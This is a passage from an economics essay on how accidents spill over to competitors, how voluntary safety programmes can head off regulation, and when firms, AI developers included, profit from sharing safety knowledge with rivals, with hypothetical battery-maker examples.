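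RC2, an American toy company, twice recalled wooden trains and accessories from the Thomas the Tank Engine range. Parents seem to have judged fairly sensibly which toys to avoid, since sales fell most for the toys most like the recalled ones. RC2's sales of Thomas vehicles that Christmas fell by 58.5%, adjusted for how well they had sold at the start of each year. Sales of Thomas vehicles made by other companies fell by 42.9%, and sales of those companies' toys that were neither vehicles nor part of the Thomas range fell by 21%.

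A firm's product range mattered a lot, perhaps more than its own recall record. Mattel had 12 recalls in 2007, yet its Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fell by 18%, less than the market did. Tomy, which had no recalls, did worse than the market. Freedman and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that parents avoiding one kind of toy often bought another kind from Mattel because it sold so many. Tomy sold mainly preschool vehicles, the kind of toy RC2 had recalled.

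Car recalls show a similar pattern. Freedman and colleagues cite two studies from the early 1980s in which buyers turned away from a recalled model and from similar-sized cars made by other firms. The studies found no such drop in demand for the recalling firm's other cars. So a competitor with a very similar product may suffer more than the recalling firm's other divisions.

The largest measured spillover onto competitors comes from the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015 Volkswagen turned out to have fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in the other German carmakers' sales with changes elsewhere in the market, and also estimated what buyers thought the cars were worth. It estimated that the scandal cut those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6% and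 lowered buyers' valuation of their vehicles by an average of $2,057.

This kind of comparison can exaggerate a spillover. If some Volkswagen customers switched to Japanese cars, the Japanese firms' sales would rise, and the other German firms would seem to have suffered more than they did. The scandal also involved deliberate deception about pollution rather than a safety accident. Even so, the other German carmakers have famous brands of their own, which evidently didn't protect them.

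### When competitors gain

A competitor's failure can also be good for business. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) measured how American bankruptcies affected the value of the bankrupt firm's competitors. On average, competitors lost 1% of their value. They lost more in industries with heavy debts, and in industries where the bankrupt firm's shares had usually moved closely with theirs, a sign that the businesses were alike. But competitors gained value in highly concentrated industries with little debt.

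Lenders seem to make a similar distinction. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* finds that firms pay more to borrow in the two years surrounding a competitor's bankruptcy, though the effect is weaker in concentrated industries.

Bankruptcy is a poor proxy for an accident, because a bankrupt firm may leave the market and give up all its customers. Jindal and Slotegraaf (2024) collect estimates showing that a bankruptcy announcement lowers the failing firm's share price by more than 20% on average, compared with 1% or less for a product recall or a data breach. After most recalls, the firm is still in business and trying to win its customers back. Competitors should therefore gain less from an accident than from a bankruptcy.

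Some evidence suggests that competitors can gain after safety failures too. Stern's *Product Recalls and New Product Development* found that when an American medical device maker had a recall, its own work on new products slowed but its competitors' sped up. When Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures and playsets, other companies' sales of different kinds of Dora toy rose by more than 40%. Children still wanted Dora, and their parents could see that an umbrella had little in common with a painted figurine. Buyers of Thomas trains had no similar alternative, because most Thomas toys were trains or accessories for them.

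Much of the difference between these cases depends on how similar the products are, whether customers can switch to a competitor, and whether they still want to. At the time of Three Mile Island, American households generally had to buy electricity from their local utility, so the accident caused the rest of the industry plenty of trouble and gave it almost no chance to win the plant owner's customers. Airlines may gain little from a rival's crash for a different reason. Freedman and colleagues note that a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman found crashes had little or no effect on demand, which would mean that few passengers look for another airline.

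The number of firms matters because competitors divide the customers who switch. Suppose that Arden, Brill and Coster each sell 100,000 batteries a year. After a fire, Coster loses 40,000 buyers, and Arden loses 5,000 of its own because of the scare. If half of Coster's lost buyers still want a battery and split evenly between Arden and Brill, Arden gains 10,000 and ends up 5,000 ahead. If only a fifth still want one, Arden gains 4,000 and ends up 1,000 behind.

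Now suppose there are thirty such firms. Even if 20,000 of Coster's buyers still want a battery, each of the other twenty-nine firms gains fewer than 700 of them, far fewer than the 5,000 it lost. This may partly explain why Lang and Stulz found gains only where a few firms dominated. Concentration doesn't guarantee a gain, though. Three firms with nearly identical batteries could all lose if the fire persuades most people to do without a battery.

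### What share prices leave out

An abnormal return combines the spillover and the competitive gain into one number. Barnett and King find almost no effect after 1989, which could mean that investors stopped worrying about other firms' accidents, or that they still worried but expected competitors to gain enough business to offset the harm.

Event studies can also miss slow losses. Freedman and colleagues followed the shares of 18 listed toy manufacturers. Between late May and the end of 2007, the shares of firms with recalls fell 25.6% and those of firms without recalls fell 7.6%, while the wider market showed no comparable break. Yet over the two days around each of the 13 recalls they could study that year, the recalling firm's abnormal return averaged −0.09%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that investors had gradually come to see a problem with the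 whole industry.

The recalls came too close together to measure each one's effect on competitors. Of the 25 recalls studied from 2004 to 2007, 23 had another recall within the surrounding 21 days. Only one, a Mattel recall in August 2007, coincided with a significant fall in competitors' shares, and one competitor, RC2, had announced disappointing earnings that day.

Share prices also don't show what investors fear. Freedman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether toy investors expected fewer customers or higher costs from new regulation. Both fears were reasonable, since sales fell and Congress passed a stricter product safety law in 2008. After Three Mile Island, utility executives expected the accident to add billions of dollars to the cost of nuclear power. After Bhopal, investors may also have feared that chemical firms would struggle to get insurance, because insurers became reluctant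 to cover any chemical operations, even harmless ones.

This makes it hard to use the 1.1% loss after Bhopal as evidence for either motive. The loss is better evidence of the value of a collective reputation if investors mainly feared that customers and neighbours would turn against chemical firms, and of the value of heading off regulation if they mainly feared new laws. Sales data can help identify reputational harm, and the toy and Volkswagen studies show directly that customers left firms that had done nothing wrong. The nuclear utilities that were in trouble with their regulator are only weak evidence that investors feared regulation, because those utilities may also have had the most dangerous plants.

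Managers may not notice a 1.1% loss, because it is small compared with the ordinary movement of a firm's share price. The five-day abnormal returns in Barnett and King's sample had a standard deviation of nearly 10%. Barnett and King take no position on whether such losses led chemical firms to regulate themselves, and think the firms were worried about a much larger accident. Their estimates can't be used to predict how much a larger accident would cost competitors, because Barnett and King left out Bhopal.

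## Can voluntary safety work keep binding rules away?

Some of the investors who sold chemical or toy shares after an accident probably expected new laws. Managers expect them too, and some have openly hoped to act before the government does. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." Theory and experiments suggest that he was partly right, since firms can sometimes prevent a strict rule by adopting a much milder restraint themselves, provided that campaigning for the rule is expensive and nearly all the firms take part.

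### Restraint, campaign, contest

Maxwell and colleagues' model (also in the journal version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 2000) is about pollution. They say the same reasoning applies more widely, and they list safety standards among their examples of self-regulation.

The firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, if at all. They cannot reverse this choice later, perhaps because they have built it into their equipment. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise for a binding rule. Organising takes effort, because people have to find out how the pollution affects them, learn what remedies exist and agree on a strategy. If they do organise, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the strictness of the rule depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever restraints now apply.

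Citizens will organise only if

U(Z₁) − U(Z₀) > f + m

Here Z₀ is the restraint the firms have already adopted, Z₁ is the total restraint after a campaign, and U is what a given amount of restraint is worth to a citizen. Each citizen's share of the organising cost is f, and m is what she spends on lobbying. The firms can keep citizens from campaigning by raising Z₀ until the left side of the inequality no longer exceeds the right. They will do so if it costs them less than the rule and the lobbying over it would.

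The home battery makers illustrate why a little restraint may be enough to keep binding rules away. Suppose households value a first safety measure at $19 million, a second at $17 million, and each further one at $2 million less than the last. If Arden, Brill and Coster do nothing, a campaign will produce a law that requires six measures, worth $84 million to households. Organising costs households $30 million and lobbying another $14 million. Households would still gain $40 million, so they campaign.

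Now suppose the three firms voluntarily adopt the first three measures, which gives households $51 million of benefit. A campaign would raise the number of measures from three to seven, adding $40 million of benefit. It would also cost households $40 million: $30 million for organising and $10 million for lobbying, on which they would spend less because they now have less to gain. Households would gain nothing overall, so they don't campaign.

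| | Firms do nothing and households campaign | Firms adopt three measures and nobody campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures in force | 6 | 3 |
| Value to households | $84 million | $51 million |
| Households' campaign costs | $44 million | $0 |
| Households' net gain | $40 million | $51 million |
| Firms' cost of the measures | $18 million | $5 million |
| Firms' lobbying costs | $10 million | $0 |
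| Firms' total cost | $28 million | $5 million |

By adopting three measures voluntarily, the firms prevent a law that would have required six. Three are enough partly because the first few measures do the most good, and partly because the firms only have to match the law's benefit to households minus what households would have spent to get it passed.

How much restraint the firms need to show depends on what it costs households to organise. At $60 million, one measure would be enough, because a campaign that ended in six measures would add $65 million of benefit but cost at least $70 million. At $75 million, households wouldn't campaign even if the firms did nothing, so the firms would do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call such citizens "blockaded". If organising were almost free, the firms might have to adopt more measures than the law would have required, and could find it cheaper to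 fight. Making campaigns easier therefore tends to increase voluntary restraint up to a point, beyond which firms may abandon it.

### When both sides gain

Households in this example are better off with half as many safety measures. Maxwell and colleagues prove that citizens always gain when firms preempt a rule, as long as neither side's lobbying makes the other's much more or less effective. Under that condition, citizens would rather campaign against firms that have already restrained themselves than against firms that have done nothing, because they spend less and end up with more restraint in total. If they then decide not to campaign at all, that must be at least as good for them as campaigning against the restrained firms. The firms gain too, because otherwise they would have chosen the lobbying fight instead.

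The gain comes largely from avoiding a political campaign on which the two sides would have spent $54 million. If a legislature had passed the same law without a fight, households would have had the full $84 million. Maxwell and colleagues also find that the political contest usually produces less restraint than is best for society, since each citizen is tempted to let others pay for the lobbying, and voluntary restraint can fall even further short.

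The proof also assumes that citizens know how much restraint the firms have adopted and what it is worth. Suppose the three measures are worth only $20 million, but households believe the firms' claim of $51 million. They don't campaign, and they get half of what a campaign would have brought them.

### The test on toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested one prediction of the model, that firms restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater. From 1987, American manufacturers had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The study examined 17 of these chemicals that no law yet limited, and releases of them fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

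The researchers compared states over those six years. They measured the threat by how many members two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had per thousand residents, because organising should be easier in states with more members. The outcome was the weight of chemicals that seven polluting industries released per dollar of goods shipped. People who care about pollution may choose to live in cleaner states, so the researchers replaced each state's actual membership with the level they would expect from its education, voting and other characteristics.

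The average state had about 2.2 members per thousand residents. Each additional member per thousand was associated with releases per dollar that were lower by about 5% of the average. This difference is modest and only just statistically significant. Nationally, releases per dollar were also falling by about 9% of the average each year, so the difference associated with one more member per thousand was about the same as half a year of the national decline.

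The result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. A state with many environmentalists also has customers, employees and neighbours who object to pollution and can put pressure on a firm without any new law. Maxwell and colleagues report that firms' share values fell by an average of $4.1 million on the day the government first published the release data, and that the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their industry peers did. They take this as a sign that easier access to information had increased the threat of regulation, but embarrassment alone might have led the firms to make the same cuts.

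They also point to Montana, the only state where releases per dollar didn't fall. They suggest that citizens there still found it too hard to organise, and mention a copper company's long political dominance. This adds little evidence, because it explains a single exception after the fact.

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It set no penalties for refusing or failing. Over the next three years releases of the 17 fell by 42%, and releases of the other reported chemicals by 22%. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators rewarded firms for joining by scrutinising them less, and that firms joined in the hope of this reward. Firms were also more likely to join in states with more environmentalists. Some voluntary restraint may therefore bring a firm gentler enforcement of existing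 rules, whether or not it prevents new ones.

### When the threat covers the whole industry

When a law would bind every firm, each has a reason to leave the work of preventing it to the others. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms that can't coordinate can still prevent the law when little restraint is needed, because each knows that the law will pass if it refuses. But they succeed in fewer cases than firms that can agree on a common level of restraint. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities should generally let firms coordinate on such restraints. In their model, having more firms doesn't necessarily make the law harder to prevent, because although free riding gets worse, the threatened law may also become milder, so less restraint would be enough.

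Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show how an industry can meet a target while some of its members do nothing. In their example, two identical factories each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and threatens both factories with a tax of $4 a unit if they miss the target. Under the tax, each would cut its emissions to 8 units and keep $64. If both join a voluntary agreement, they share the cuts. If only one joins, it has to make all of them. One factory's profit then depends on what the other does:

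| | Other factory joins | Other factory stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | $96 | $84 |
| Stays out | $100 | $64 |

Each factory does better by staying out if the other joins. If the other stays out, it does better by joining and making all the cuts itself, because the tax would be worse. So one factory cuts its emissions to 6 units and the other carries on as before.

In larger industries, the agreement is stable with the smallest number of members for whom it is no worse than the tax. With thirty such factories and the same average cut, that number is ten. Each of the ten cuts its emissions to 4 units, and the other twenty make no cuts. If one of the ten left, the remaining nine would rather pay the tax, so nobody leaves. The industry meets its target, but at three times the cost of sharing the cuts equally, because each further cut is more expensive than the last.

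The ten may never start, however. No factory can meet the target for thirty by itself, so it has no reason to act if the others don't. Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms will settle on the agreement because some gain from it and none lose. Somebody still has to bring them together, which a trade association can do.

Threats like these have produced real agreements. Dawson and Segerson cite the German energy industry, which faced a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms that faced a packaging tax. They also quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association signed for its industry. The survey reported more concern about whether the agreements would last than about the lost environmental benefit. Delmas and Keller (2005), who studied an EPA programme to reduce municipal waste, similarly argue that free riders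 can destroy a programme's credibility. Members may therefore have to police one another, and McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that most of the theory had ignored the cost of doing so.

In these models, each firm exercises restraint at its own plant. But if legislators are counting battery fires across the whole industry, Arden may be able to reduce the count more cheaply by giving Coster its test than by making its own batteries even safer. Some agreements may exist mainly to share methods in this way. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, describe a kind of agreement that is essentially a way to spread cost-effective methods of cutting emissions.

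### The risk of showing what is possible

Maxwell and colleagues assume that everyone knows what restraint costs. In practice, firms know much more about these costs than legislators do, and voluntary action can reveal them. Maxwell's co-author Thomas Lyon explains in the magazine *Regulation* (2003) that when a company meets a goal voluntarily, regulators may infer that they could make others meet it at modest cost. The company itself may then have to do more, because it has shown that it can.

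Suppose the battery makers have told legislators that the fire-risk testing in a proposed bill would cost $500 a battery. Arden then begins testing every battery for $5 and shares the test with its rivals. Once legislators learn the true cost, they may doubt what the firms have said about the cost of everything else in the bill. Arden could have avoided this risk by keeping the test secret, but then the test couldn't have helped persuade legislators to drop the bill.

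This could help to explain an episode that Lyon describes. A joint project between the Natural Resources Defense Council and Dow Chemical at a plant in Midland, Michigan, cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved Dow $5.6 million a year. The Council then contacted 65 other firms about similar projects, but none accepted. Some of them may have been afraid of showing regulators how cheap the cuts were. Lyon doesn't suggest this, and the firms may just have doubted the savings or not wanted environmentalists in their plants.

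The risk is probably greatest when a regulator already has the power to tighten a rule and lacks only the evidence to justify doing so. If each new rule needs a new statute, legislators who learn that a measure is cheap must still get enough votes to pass it.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

All these models assume that restraint by firms makes people less willing to fight for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In the packaging case, either half or all of the companies would make their containers from either 30% or 70% recycled material.

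Malhotra and colleagues report that relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter rules. In an article about the research, Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of the political outcome. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of the simulations without any voluntary programme, 16% if every company joined a weak programme, and 4% if every company joined a strong one. Although a container with 30% recycled content falls far short of a ban on plastic containers, the weak programme reduced the supporters' success rate by about four-fifths as much as the strong one did.

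The number of companies taking part mattered more than how ambitious their commitments were. In an earlier draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they make the more cautious claim that the effect was strongest when all of them did.

The simulated outcomes may exaggerate what firms can achieve, since nobody in the experiments was considering a real bill. People who answer the same question twice, with a reassuring fact in between, may also suspect that the researchers expect their support to fall. Plastic waste is a familiar problem that builds up slowly, and support for a new law may be harder to weaken in the weeks after a disaster.

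If the finding holds more widely, the ten participating factories in the Dawson and Segerson example would satisfy a regulator who looks only at total emissions but would have trouble persuading voters, who would see that two-thirds of the industry had stayed out. Firms that need to convince the public therefore have a strong reason to bring in their laggards. This can encourage them to share safety knowledge, because Coster can't join a programme that requires a fire test unless it has one. But if a weak programme is nearly as persuasive as a strong one, the firms can choose a standard that Coster already meets, without teaching it anything.

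### Do voluntary programmes displace better rules?

Critics worry about how easily weak programmes win people over. Malhotra concludes that greenwashing, meaning environmental claims with little behind them, may work if a whole industry takes part. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler accept that self-regulation can save money but warn that its benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on firms making a genuine effort. Firms can also use a programme as an excuse. According to a 1990 article cited by Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide had already used its membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, to justify refusing stricter environmental practices.

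Relying on voluntary measures can also cause harmful delays. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of how regulators, firms and boycotts interact, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. If battery fires continue for three years while legislators wait to see whether the firms' own measures work, households suffer the damage from those fires even if the measures eventually work.

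Voluntary programmes run by governments can also weaken laws. In Lyon's example, President Clinton's administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993, abandoned it by June, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Lyon argues that if firms expect such offers when a bill fails, they will spend more on defeating the bill and do less on their own initiative in the meantime.

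Defenders reply that critics compare voluntary programmes with laws that legislatures would never have passed. According to Lyon, American agencies usually turn to voluntary programmes because political resistance has ruled out anything stronger. Private rules can also apply widely. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014) cites an estimate that private certification governs 14% of the world's temperate forests and 7% of its fisheries. Those figures don't show whether the forests and fisheries are in better condition.

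The difficulty with this reply is that if a legislature is too deadlocked to pass anything, firms have nothing to preempt, and in the model of Maxwell and colleagues they would do nothing. A voluntary programme that achieves a lot in those conditions must have another cause, perhaps pressure from customers or activists, or a subsidy. Firms have a reason to preempt a law only if it might pass, so there is always a chance that the law would have passed without their programme and done more. Trading a law for voluntary action looks best for the public when the law was unlikely to pass, campaigning for it would have been costly, and outsiders can check what the firms have done. It looks worst when a good law was close to passing and the firms' claims are hard to verify.

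### When a firm wants the rule

The argument so far assumes that every firm wants to avoid the rule. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, all firms are identical and no new ones can enter, so a rule can never give one firm an advantage over another. Real firms differ, and a firm may benefit from a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs.

Suppose the licensing law would cost Arden $1 million a year, because its batteries already pass the test, and would cost Coster $6 million. Coster would have to charge more, and some of its customers would switch to Arden. If those customers would bring Arden more than $1 million a year in profit, Arden should lobby for the law.

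Lyon gives an example from the American coal industry. In the late 1970s, producers of high-sulphur coal in the east joined environmentalists in supporting a rule that required scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, on all new coal-fired power plants. The rule applied even to plants that burned low-sulphur coal, so western producers lost much of the advantage of selling a cleaner fuel.

Voluntary action can encourage stricter rules that benefit the company taking it, as it did for the chemical company DuPont. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols. By the 1970s its patents had expired and the business had low profit margins. In 1987 an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, called for halving CFC production by 1999. When new evidence in March 1988 linked the gases to the loss of the ozone layer, DuPont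 volunteered to stop making them by 1999 and accelerated its research into alternatives. In June 1990 governments amended the treaty to end production by 2000, and many observers credited DuPont's decision with encouraging them. DuPont gained more than any other company from the stricter rule because it was well ahead in making the alternatives.

DuPont's decision showed governments that a ban was affordable. Such a signal threatens a firm that hopes to avoid regulation, but here it helped DuPont. Lyon thinks politicians may find this kind of evidence more credible than lobbying. He believes the environmental benefit probably outweighed any harm to competition in this case, but sees no guarantee that it always will. Denicolo (2008) likewise finds that firms may go beyond what the law requires even when a tougher law would be bad for society.

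Firms in the same industry can disagree about whether they want binding rules. Lyon found American energy-intensive industries divided over climate change in 2003, with some firms vehemently opposed to action and others hoping to profit from mandatory limits. The aluminium company Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5% below their 1990 level, testified in favour of a law and wanted it to give credit for past reductions.

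A firm that wants a rule may do and publicize as much visible safety work as one that wants to prevent it, but it has reason to keep what it learns from rivals. Arden wants Coster to pass the fire test if it hopes to stop the licensing law. But if Arden hopes to profit from the law, it will show legislators that its own batteries pass and keep the method secret, because helping Coster comply more cheaply would reduce Arden's advantage.

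## When do the two motives make it pay to help a rival?

A firm that fears both a rival's accident and a new law can still do better by keeping its fire test secret. Felstead accepts that the market or the fear of costly regulation may give AI developers a profit motive for safety, but warns that fierce competition can distort how they weigh costs and benefits. A short formula can illustrate those costs and benefits, though it is not a result from the literature and its numbers are invented.

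### Adding up the gains and losses

Suppose that giving Coster the test would lower Coster's chance of a disaster by D. A disaster would cost Arden S in spillover. It would also add q to the chance of binding rules, which would cost Arden R. On the other side, Arden would make a competitive gain of B from Coster's lost customers. Arden profits from sharing if

D × (S + q × R − B) > C

where C is everything Arden gives up by sharing, including its lead over Coster and the risk of a leak or a lawsuit. The bracket is the net cost to Arden of one disaster at Coster.

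Suppose the battery makers have grown and Arden is now worth $100 billion. The test would lower Coster's chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost Arden $2 billion in spillover, add 20 percentage points to the chance of a law costing it $5 billion, and bring it $1.5 billion of Coster's business. Arden's net loss from a disaster would be $1.5 billion (2 + 0.2 × 5 − 1.5), so a one-point reduction in its chance is worth $15 million to Arden. Arden should therefore share if sharing costs it $5 million, as it might for a test or a warning, but not if it costs $100 million, as it might for a technique that customers notice.

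Neither motive would be enough on its own here. Without the threat of a law, sharing would be worth $5 million, which only just covers the cost of giving away the test. Without the spillover, Arden would expect a net gain of $500 million from Coster's disaster.

D can't be larger than Coster's chance of a disaster without the technique. For a $100 million gift to pay at these figures, D would have to be about 6.7 percentage points, so Arden would never give the technique to a rival whose chance of a disaster was lower than that, even if the technique worked perfectly. D also depends on how Coster responds, since it may ignore the technique or use the extra safety to move faster.

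Event studies measure roughly the whole bracket, not just S. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, chemical firms lost 1.1% of their market value after an average accident at another firm in the same line of business, which would be $1.1 billion for a company of Arden's size. Using that 1.1% as S and then adding the cost of regulation would count the regulation twice. The estimate may also be too high for this purpose. If Coster's fire reveals a fault that Arden's batteries share, part of the fall in Arden's shares reflects a danger that would exist even without the fire.

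Managers act on their beliefs about these quantities, and they may not think about them until something goes wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an example from American nuclear power. From 1975 the law made every operator help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, which put part of S into statute. The operators still formed no effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. Trout points out that they would have had to pay only after an accident, which presumably seemed remote.

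### When a rival's disaster is good for business

If B were $3.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion, a disaster at Coster would leave Arden $500 million better off. Giving Coster the test would then cost Arden an expected $5 million on top of C. Arden would lose by sharing the test even if C were zero, and the better the test worked, the more Arden would lose. This may be one reason there is so little sign of AI developers warning each other about flaws.

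Arden is more likely to gain overall from a small accident at Coster than from a large one. It can win no more business from Coster than Coster has, but the spillover and the cost of new rules can keep growing with the harm. Arden might therefore share what it knows about preventing a fire that kills a family, but keep to itself how to prevent a battery from failing in cold weather.

AI developers may likewise give up less by sharing knowledge about rare catastrophes than by sharing knowledge about everyday reliability. Trout argues that a developer that stopped its models from making things up would gain a substantial competitive advantage, while work on rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage. If Trout is right, developers also have less commercial reason to produce knowledge about catastrophes.

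In the extreme case, a disaster leaves no customers to win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology, where a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and there is an equilibrium in which the leading firm pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. In between, either can happen. So a shared danger can lead firms that care only about profit to restrain themselves without any regulation. The model doesn't show that they would exchange knowledge, though, because they choose only their speed, and safety improves at a fixed rate that neither can affect.

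For a disaster that wiped out Arden, S in the formula would be $100 billion and B would be zero. Lowering the probability of that disaster by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion to Arden, ten times what it would lose by giving away the technique.

But C may be much larger too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that compete for a commercial prize but would all lose everything in a catastrophe. In its baseline scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each lab may spend on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition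 so that the labs would race at that speed, so the model is not evidence of how hard real labs will race. It shows that firms with everything to lose may still take large risks for a prize. Such firms would give up a great deal by sharing any technique that helped a rival reach the prize first.

### When the firm wants the law

R is negative for a firm that expects to profit from regulation. If the law would earn Arden $5 billion by burdening its rivals, the bracket becomes 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −$0.5 billion, and Arden should keep the test to itself. A firm that expects a smaller profit may still gain by helping. If the law would earn Arden only $1 billion, preventing the disaster would still be worth $3 million to it, enough to justify a warning that costs almost nothing.

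Lenox notes that the leading firms in a voluntary programme may lobby the government to impose the programme's standard on the whole industry, which also makes it harder for new firms to enter. These leading firms may gain nothing from a disaster, because they hope to get the law without one.

This is why q has to be the *added* chance of binding rules if Coster has a fire. If the law is certain to pass anyway, preventing the fire won't stop it, and q is zero. It is also zero if the legislature is so deadlocked that it wouldn't pass the law even after a disaster. The fear of regulation gives Arden the most reason to help Coster when an accident would decide whether the law passes.

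### More than one rival

If Arden gives the technique to several equally risky rivals, the benefits roughly add up. Each recipient's lower chance of a disaster is worth $15 million to Arden, so sharing with seven is worth $105 million. If the $100 million is the value of Arden's whole lead, which disappears however many firms receive the technique, Arden should give it to seven firms or to none. If each new recipient costs Arden another $100 million, each one increases Arden's net loss. Adding up the benefits is less accurate when disasters are likely, because a second fire does less harm to a reputation that the first has already ruined.

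Arden's calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If Coster's disaster would also cost Brill $1.5 billion, sharing the test is worth $30 million to Arden and Brill together. But if sharing costs Arden $20 million, Arden will keep the test to itself, because its own benefit is only $15 million.

Coster has the most to gain and could pay Arden for the test. If a disaster would cost Coster $10 billion, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $100 million to Coster, and a fee of $10 million would leave both firms better off. But Coster can't judge what the test is worth until it knows about the charging fault, and once Arden has explained the fault, Coster may be able to find its own test.

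### Why sharing escapes dilution

When Arden improves only its own batteries by d, the average quality of n firms rises by d/n, so the 12-point improvement in the earlier example earned it only $40,000 a year in an industry of thirty. If Arden instead discovers how to make the improvement and all n firms adopt it, the average rises by d. The 12-point improvement then earns Arden $1.2 million a year, whether the industry has three firms or thirty.

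Sharing has this effect because using knowledge doesn't use it up. Arden pays once to discover the improvement, and every firm can then apply it, though each must pay to do so. If applying it costs $300,000 a year, Coster would earn only $40,000 of that back from a better common reputation in an industry of thirty. It would adopt the improvement only if it also gained in some other way, perhaps through fewer lawsuits. So sharing does the most good when knowledge is expensive to discover and cheap to use, like a fire test that takes a year to develop and costs $5 a battery to run.

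Gan finds a similar effect in a model of AI capability research, where each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, one lab's research would move all of them forward. Each lab would bear all the danger its research added, and none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this, since they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

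### Helping the weakest firm

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasts the usual assumption that individual contributions add up with two other rules for combining them. Under the weakest-link rule only the smallest contribution counts, and under the best-shot rule only the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the weakest-link rule with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

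*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* describes a situation in which the public judges an industry by its worst firm. Suppose this is true of home batteries, and that Arden's batteries score 90 for safety, Brill's 80 and Coster's 50. Raising Coster's score to 70 would lift the shared reputation by 20 points, while raising Arden's to 100 would leave it unchanged. Once Coster passes 80, Brill becomes the weakest firm, and further help to Coster no longer improves the shared reputation. If the public judged by the average instead, a 20-point gain would help the shared reputation equally at Coster or Brill.

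Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, the firm with the lowest ratio of benefits to costs sets the level for everyone, because no firm has a reason to do more. A larger group is worse off because it is more likely to include a firm with very high costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find that lowering even one participant's costs benefits all of them. This suggests that a gift to Coster could both improve Coster's batteries and make it worthwhile for Arden and Brill to improve their own.

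Under the payoff condition, a firm gains most from helping its least safe rival, even if the public doesn't judge the industry by its worst firm. Suppose the test prevents a third of disasters, and that Coster has a 3% chance of one and Brill a 0.3% chance. Giving Coster the test is worth $15 million to Arden, and giving it to Brill is worth $1.5 million. If each gift costs $5 million, it pays Arden to help Coster but not Brill.

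This works only if Coster is careless because safety is expensive or difficult for it. A firm may also be careless because it has little to lose. Trout describes how a company that couldn't pay for the damage it might cause has less reason to prevent it. Free knowledge makes safety cheaper for such a company but doesn't give it more to lose.

### Who pays for the discovery?

Discovering the test follows the best-shot rule, since only one firm has to succeed. In Varian's model, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. Leaving the research to one firm isn't wasteful, but that firm considers only its own benefit when it decides how much to do.

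Suppose the test would cost $40 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of the three battery makers once all of them had it. Together they would gain $90 million, but no firm would develop it alone. If it cost only $20 million, any one of them would profit from developing it but would profit more if another firm developed it first, so all three might wait.

Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these ideas in experiments where participants contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. For safety knowledge, that would make it harder to get firms to make discoveries than to get them to use the ones they are given.

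Trout suspects that AI developers underfund exploratory safety research because they must pay for it in advance and much of the benefit goes to others. The problem is smaller for incremental improvements to existing methods, which make up much of current safety research. One solution is for someone else to fund the research. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute to develop safety technology and rate how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in concluding that insurers could do the same for AI.

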